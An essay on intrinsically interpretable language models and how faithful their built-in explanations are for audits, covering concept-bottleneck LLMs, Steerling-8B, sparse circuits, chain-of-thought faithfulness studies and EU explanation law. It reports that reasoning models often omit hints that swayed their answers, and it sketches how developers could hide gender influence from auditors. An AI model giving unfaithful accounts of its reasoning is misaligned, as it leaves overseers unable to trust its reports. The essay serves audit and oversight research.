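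Most designs for language models with built-in explanations are new. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers had tested most of them only at small or moderate scale. It counts a design as intrinsically interpretable if changing the displayed parts directly changes the output. It includes designs that let some information bypass the displayed parts, and this bypass matters a great deal in an audit.

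### Concept layers in language models

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) converted existing language models into concept models, some for classifying texts and some for writing them. The classifiers follow the strict design of Koh and colleagues, in which the prediction depends entirely on the concept scores. ChatGPT proposed concepts for each label, such as "overpriced" for negative customer reviews, and a linear layer predicts the label from their scores. On film reviews, the classifier was 94.1% accurate, compared with 94.6% for an ordinary network.

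When the researchers removed the concept "overpriced" from the customer-review classifier, 2,726 test predictions changed from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 79% of those reviews as complaining about the price. This is good evidence that the concept affected the predictions and mostly meant what its name suggests.

The way Sun and colleagues trained the concepts gives some reason for doubt. They automatically scored each training text on every concept, then set the score to zero for any concept that ChatGPT had proposed for a label other than the text's own. A favourable review that complains about prices would therefore count in training as not mentioning them. This step raised accuracy on customer reviews from 93.1% to 98.1%, but it also means the displayed concepts fit the verdict partly because training made them fit.

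Generating text is harder to explain than classifying it, because a few concepts can't determine the next word. Sun and colleagues added unlabelled neurons beside the concept layer in their text-generating model, which they built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They warn that the model may come to rely on these neurons and make the concepts irrelevant. To reduce this risk, they train a small network to predict the concept from the unlabelled neurons, and train those neurons to make the prediction fail.

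The result was tested by setting one concept to a high value and the others to zero. The model then wrote 100 tokens, and a classifier checked whether the text matched the concept. The table compares how often the generated text matched with how often the concept layer correctly recognised the concept in existing texts.

| Texts and number of concepts | Concept recognised: without / with safeguard | Writing matches the chosen concept: without / with safeguard |
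|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 | 96.8% / 96.4% | 57% / 82% |
| Customer reviews, 2 | 98.3% / 98.6% | 69% / 95% |
| News, 4 | 94.2% / 94.4% | 52% / 85% |
| Encyclopedia entries, 14 | 99.3% / 99.2% | 21% / 76% |

Without the safeguard, the model recognised the topic of nearly every encyclopedia entry, but choosing a topic produced a matching text only 21% of the time. Someone watching the concept scores would almost always have seen the right topic and could easily have assumed that it was steering the text. This happened without anyone intending to deceive, and it is the best evidence that a large language model can display accurate concepts that have little influence on what it writes.

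The small guessing network is not part of the finished model, so an auditor can't tell from its architecture whether the developer used the safeguard. The auditor has to change the concepts and look at what the model writes. Even with the safeguard, the concepts cover only the topic or the tone, and the unlabelled neurons determine most of the rest.

### A commercial model with 33,000 named concepts

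The most ambitious attempt so far is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model that the company Guide Labs released in February 2026. *Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026) describes it as the first interpretable model that can trace any token it generates to the prompt, to concepts a person can understand and to its training data. Since June, the company has offered the model by invitation in a product that *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) calls "the first inherently interpretable AI platform".

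Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it works. A fairly ordinary transformer turns the text into a vector h for each position. A concept module, with about 4% of the parameters, then estimates how strongly each concept is present and adds up the vectors of the active ones. This gives one vector k for about 33,000 named concepts and another vector u for about 100,000 concepts that the model forms without labels. The remainder is the residual:

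ε = h − k − u

The last layer receives k + u + ε and gives every possible token a score. Because this layer is linear, each token's score is an exact sum of contributions from the concepts and the residual. In the later versions, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at once.

Substituting the formula for ε gives k + u + (h − k − u) = h, so the last layer receives the same vector as it would without the module. Any other way of splitting h would also add up exactly, including one with misleading concepts, so the exact sum is little evidence that the concepts are right. In the knee model of Koh and colleagues, by contrast, the grade depends only on the ten findings.

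The split therefore means something only if the residual is small and the concepts deserve their names. Madsen and colleagues randomly drop the residual during training so that the model relies on it less. They then measure how much of each token's score comes from the concepts:

share = (|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|)

Each term is a contribution to the score, and the bars denote its absolute value. The average share was 87.6% before the final training on instructions and 89.3% after it.

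This measure counts the unnamed concepts as explained, and a developer could inflate it. Suppose the named concepts contribute 1 to a token's score, the unnamed ones 2 and the residual 1. The score is 4 and the share is 75%. If the named concepts contributed 6 and the unnamed ones −3 instead, the score would still be 4, but the share would be 90%. The user would see much more named evidence for the same output.

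There is no sign that Guide Labs did this, and its training discourages overlap between named and unnamed concepts. But Madsen and colleagues' measure of that overlap rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction training, and they don't know why. It is therefore less clear how credit divides between named and unnamed concepts in the instruction-trained model, the version most people would use.

Removing the residual altogether is a better test, because the output then has to come from the concepts. Guide Labs reports that this had only a small effect on several benchmarks. In smaller trials, however, Madsen and colleagues found that models built without a residual lost capability, and they decided to keep the residual for that reason. Removing it also leaves the unnamed concepts in place, so the test can't show that the named ones are enough to produce the output.

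### Do the concepts deserve their names?

Steerling's concept names come from an automatic system that labelled the training texts. In a blind study, people rated how well names fitted the words typical of a concept. The system's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names other people wrote. The names are evidently sensible, but the study compared them with the training data, not with what the model had learned.

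Other tests do involve the model. If one passage contains a concept and another doesn't, Steerling gives the first the higher score 96.2% of the time. An automatic judge compared each concept's name with the tokens that the concept makes most likely, and rated the match 3.81 out of 5 on average. Neither test rules out leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender.

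Adding a concept's vector to Steerling's internal state changes what it writes. Before the researchers trained the model to respond to added concepts, texts written with a concept added scored 1.07 out of 2 for containing it, compared with 0.03 for texts without the change. Some less common concepts never activated, however strongly the researchers added them. The training raised the score to 1.25. This is useful for controlling the model, but the higher score is weaker evidence about what the concepts do in ordinary use, because the model was trained to respond to the change being tested.

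Steerling's other two explanations are not part of its computation in the same way. Guide Labs finds the important words in a prompt with integrated gradients, an existing post-hoc method. The method works better here because Steerling was trained to fill in blanked-out tokens, so a blank is a familiar stand-in for a missing word. A separate search finds training passages that resemble the output. The February announcement described these passages as the data that "drove the output", but Madsen and colleagues claim only similarity, not causation.

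Nobody appears to have published an attempt to fake Steerling's explanations. A developer could probably adapt the attention penalty of Pruthi and colleagues by penalising the displayed contribution of any concept related to gender. Training could then move information about gender into unnamed concepts, the residual or a harmless-sounding concept such as "sports", so Steerling would have more ways around the penalty than the small text models did. Researchers could test this, since Guide Labs has released the model's parameters.

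Success at this size also wouldn't show what is possible for the most capable models. Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, ahead of Llama 2 7B at 48.2% but behind Llama 3 8B at 60.0%, which used about 16 times as much computing power in training. Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models of several sizes and found that the penalty for adding concepts stayed roughly constant while their measures of interpretability improved. This is encouraging, but those measures include the inflatable share and the automatic judge, and none of them tests whether a dishonest developer could fake the explanations.

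### Fewer connections

Another approach is to simplify the network itself. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. Each neuron then has few connections, so researchers can sometimes trace the small group of neurons that performs a simple task, such as closing a string in code with the matching quotation mark.

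These models don't show an explanation beside each output. A researcher has to choose a task, remove every part of the model that the task doesn't need, and study what is left. A dishonest developer therefore has less to fake, because there is no separate display to manipulate. But each explanation covers only one narrow task, and according to the survey, these models lose capability and are hard to scale.

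The OpenAI researchers have also trained sparse and ordinary models together, with linear maps between them, so that features found in the sparse model can help explain the ordinary one. This might make the method useful for larger models, but Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another then applies again.

### Written reasoning

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning looks like a built-in explanation, and it can affect the answer because the model processes its own text as it continues. But nothing forces the answer to depend on the reasons given. An extractor-classifier model at least restricts its classifier to the extracted part of the input, whereas a language model still has access to the whole question when it writes the answer.

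In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

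The hints were artificial, so the 61% to 75% figures don't measure how often written reasoning is false in general. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary questions instead. It asked models whether one thing was larger or earlier than another, then repeated the question with the two swapped. If a model consistently says yes to both and gives a plausible argument each time, those arguments can't be accurate accounts of what decided its answers. This happened for 13% of the question pairs with GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% with DeepSeek R1, and 0.04% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it wrote out its reasoning.

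The two studies are fairly consistent. A model may have nothing to hide in a simple comparison and still leave out an influence that would look bad or irrelevant. An auditor checking for discrimination is mainly interested in such influences, so the low rates in the comparison study are not very reassuring. The auditor could repeat the hint study with an applicant's gender in place of the hint. The models tested are more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

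### When the provider supplies both the model and the explanation

In an audit, unlike in ordinary debugging, the people involved may want different things. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, by Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, attributes this distinction to Bordt and colleagues (2022). A data scientist debugging the company's own model wants the most informative explanation. A bank that has refused someone a loan may prefer the explanation least likely to lead to a complaint.

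With post-hoc methods, the bank doesn't even have to lie, because it can choose among explanations that are all technically correct. Goethals and colleagues compared ten programs that look for changes that would have got a rejected applicant the loan. The programs' answers varied so widely that the bank could include any feature in the explanation, or leave it out, by switching programs. It could also change a program's settings, or rerun a program with a random component until it gave a convenient answer.

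A built-in explanation removes much of this freedom, because the model computes one set of concept scores or similarities for each input. An auditor with the parameters can repeat the computation and confirm that the bank hasn't made up the numbers, which is an advantage over post-hoc explanations. But the bank still chooses which model to train and how many of the numbers to display.

Goethals and colleagues saw no manipulation problem for inherently transparent models, though they thought the question deserved research. They are probably right about their example, a small decision tree, because a person can read every step. But Azzolin and colleagues' planted explanations show that this view doesn't extend to networks that merely have an explanation built in. A concept language model is much closer to those networks than to a small tree.

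Auditing is harder without access to the model's parameters. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers an auditor who can only submit inputs and collect predictions with their explanations. The auditor looks for contradictions, such as two similar cases whose explanations imply the same prediction but whose actual predictions differ. The paper proves that this can take an enormous number of queries when the inputs have many features. If each explanation applies only to inputs very close to the one it explains, the auditor will almost never find a second input to which it applies, and a provider could invent every explanation without contradicting itself.

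Their setting covers explanations of single decisions in general, including built-in explanations sent over the internet. The auditor sees a list of concepts but can't tell whether the model computed it or another program added it afterwards, and so has to rely on the provider's claim that the explanation is built in.

Schneider and colleagues proved that some lies are undetectable without outside knowledge. If a provider always swaps the labels "cat" and "dog" and explains each consistently, someone who doesn't know the animals can't notice. The same applies to swapped concept names. Checking names against labelled examples is feasible for a dozen concepts but a large job for 33,000.

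### A number that is there and an influence that isn't

Suppose a bank uses a concept language model to assess loan applications. For one refusal, the model displays "unstable income" with a contribution of 1.2 and "existing debts" with 0.8. An auditor with access to the model's parameters can prove that both numbers entered the calculation. The auditor can also remove either concept at the last layer, which changes the score by exactly that concept's contribution, but this test only repeats the arithmetic.

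Neither check proves that gender played no part. The "unstable income" concept, or an unnamed one, might partly encode gender. The displayed explanation is much better evidence that one factor influenced the decision than that another didn't, but companies under audit mostly want to show that a factor had no influence. To test that, the auditor still has to change the applicant's gender and see whether the decision changes, as with a black box.

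Even so, the structure gives the auditor claims to test. The bank has committed itself to a list of concepts, a share for the residual and a meaning for each name, and any of these could be wrong. Sun and colleagues could change the concepts in their first writing model, which is how they discovered that those concepts had little effect on its output. In an ordinary language model, an auditor would first have to find such a concept, if it existed at all.

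People may trust the display before anyone has done this work. In an experiment with 200 participants, Schneider and colleagues found that deceptive explanations of text classifications could fool people. The explanations were post-hoc, but the participants saw only highlighted words and would probably have reacted similarly to a built-in display. Software did better than people, detecting even fairly subtle deception with more than 80% accuracy when the researchers trained it on labelled examples of honest and deceptive explanations. A real auditor may not have such examples.

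Companies' descriptions of their models could add to this trust. Madsen and colleagues state that inherent interpretability does not mean total transparency, and Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the company's summary of their report, calls Steerling "not a fully transparent model". But a customer who reads only that Clarity is inherently interpretable and that other systems are black boxes could reasonably expect more transparency than this.

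### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made using high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or job applications. Under Article 86, if a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these rules, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone those for high-risk systems.

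Under the Act, the developer of a general-purpose language model must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training content, but doesn't have to explain individual outputs. The right to an explanation can apply once someone uses the model in a high-risk system.

None of these provisions requires a self-explaining model or specifies a test of faithfulness. A list of concepts could help describe the main elements of a decision, but it wouldn't be enough alone. The person is also entitled to know what role the system played, for example whether an employee reviewed its recommendation or simply accepted it.

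The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's older privacy law, may set a stricter standard for faithfulness. It entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. In one case, a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held in February 2025 that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough.

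Because of the word "actually", an explanation that leaves out gender when the model used it would fail this standard, however readable it was and wherever in the model it came from. But the bank or phone company is usually the one that has to answer the customer, and it may have bought the model from someone else. If it has only the supplier's display, it can pass on the explanation in good faith without knowing whether the explanation is true.
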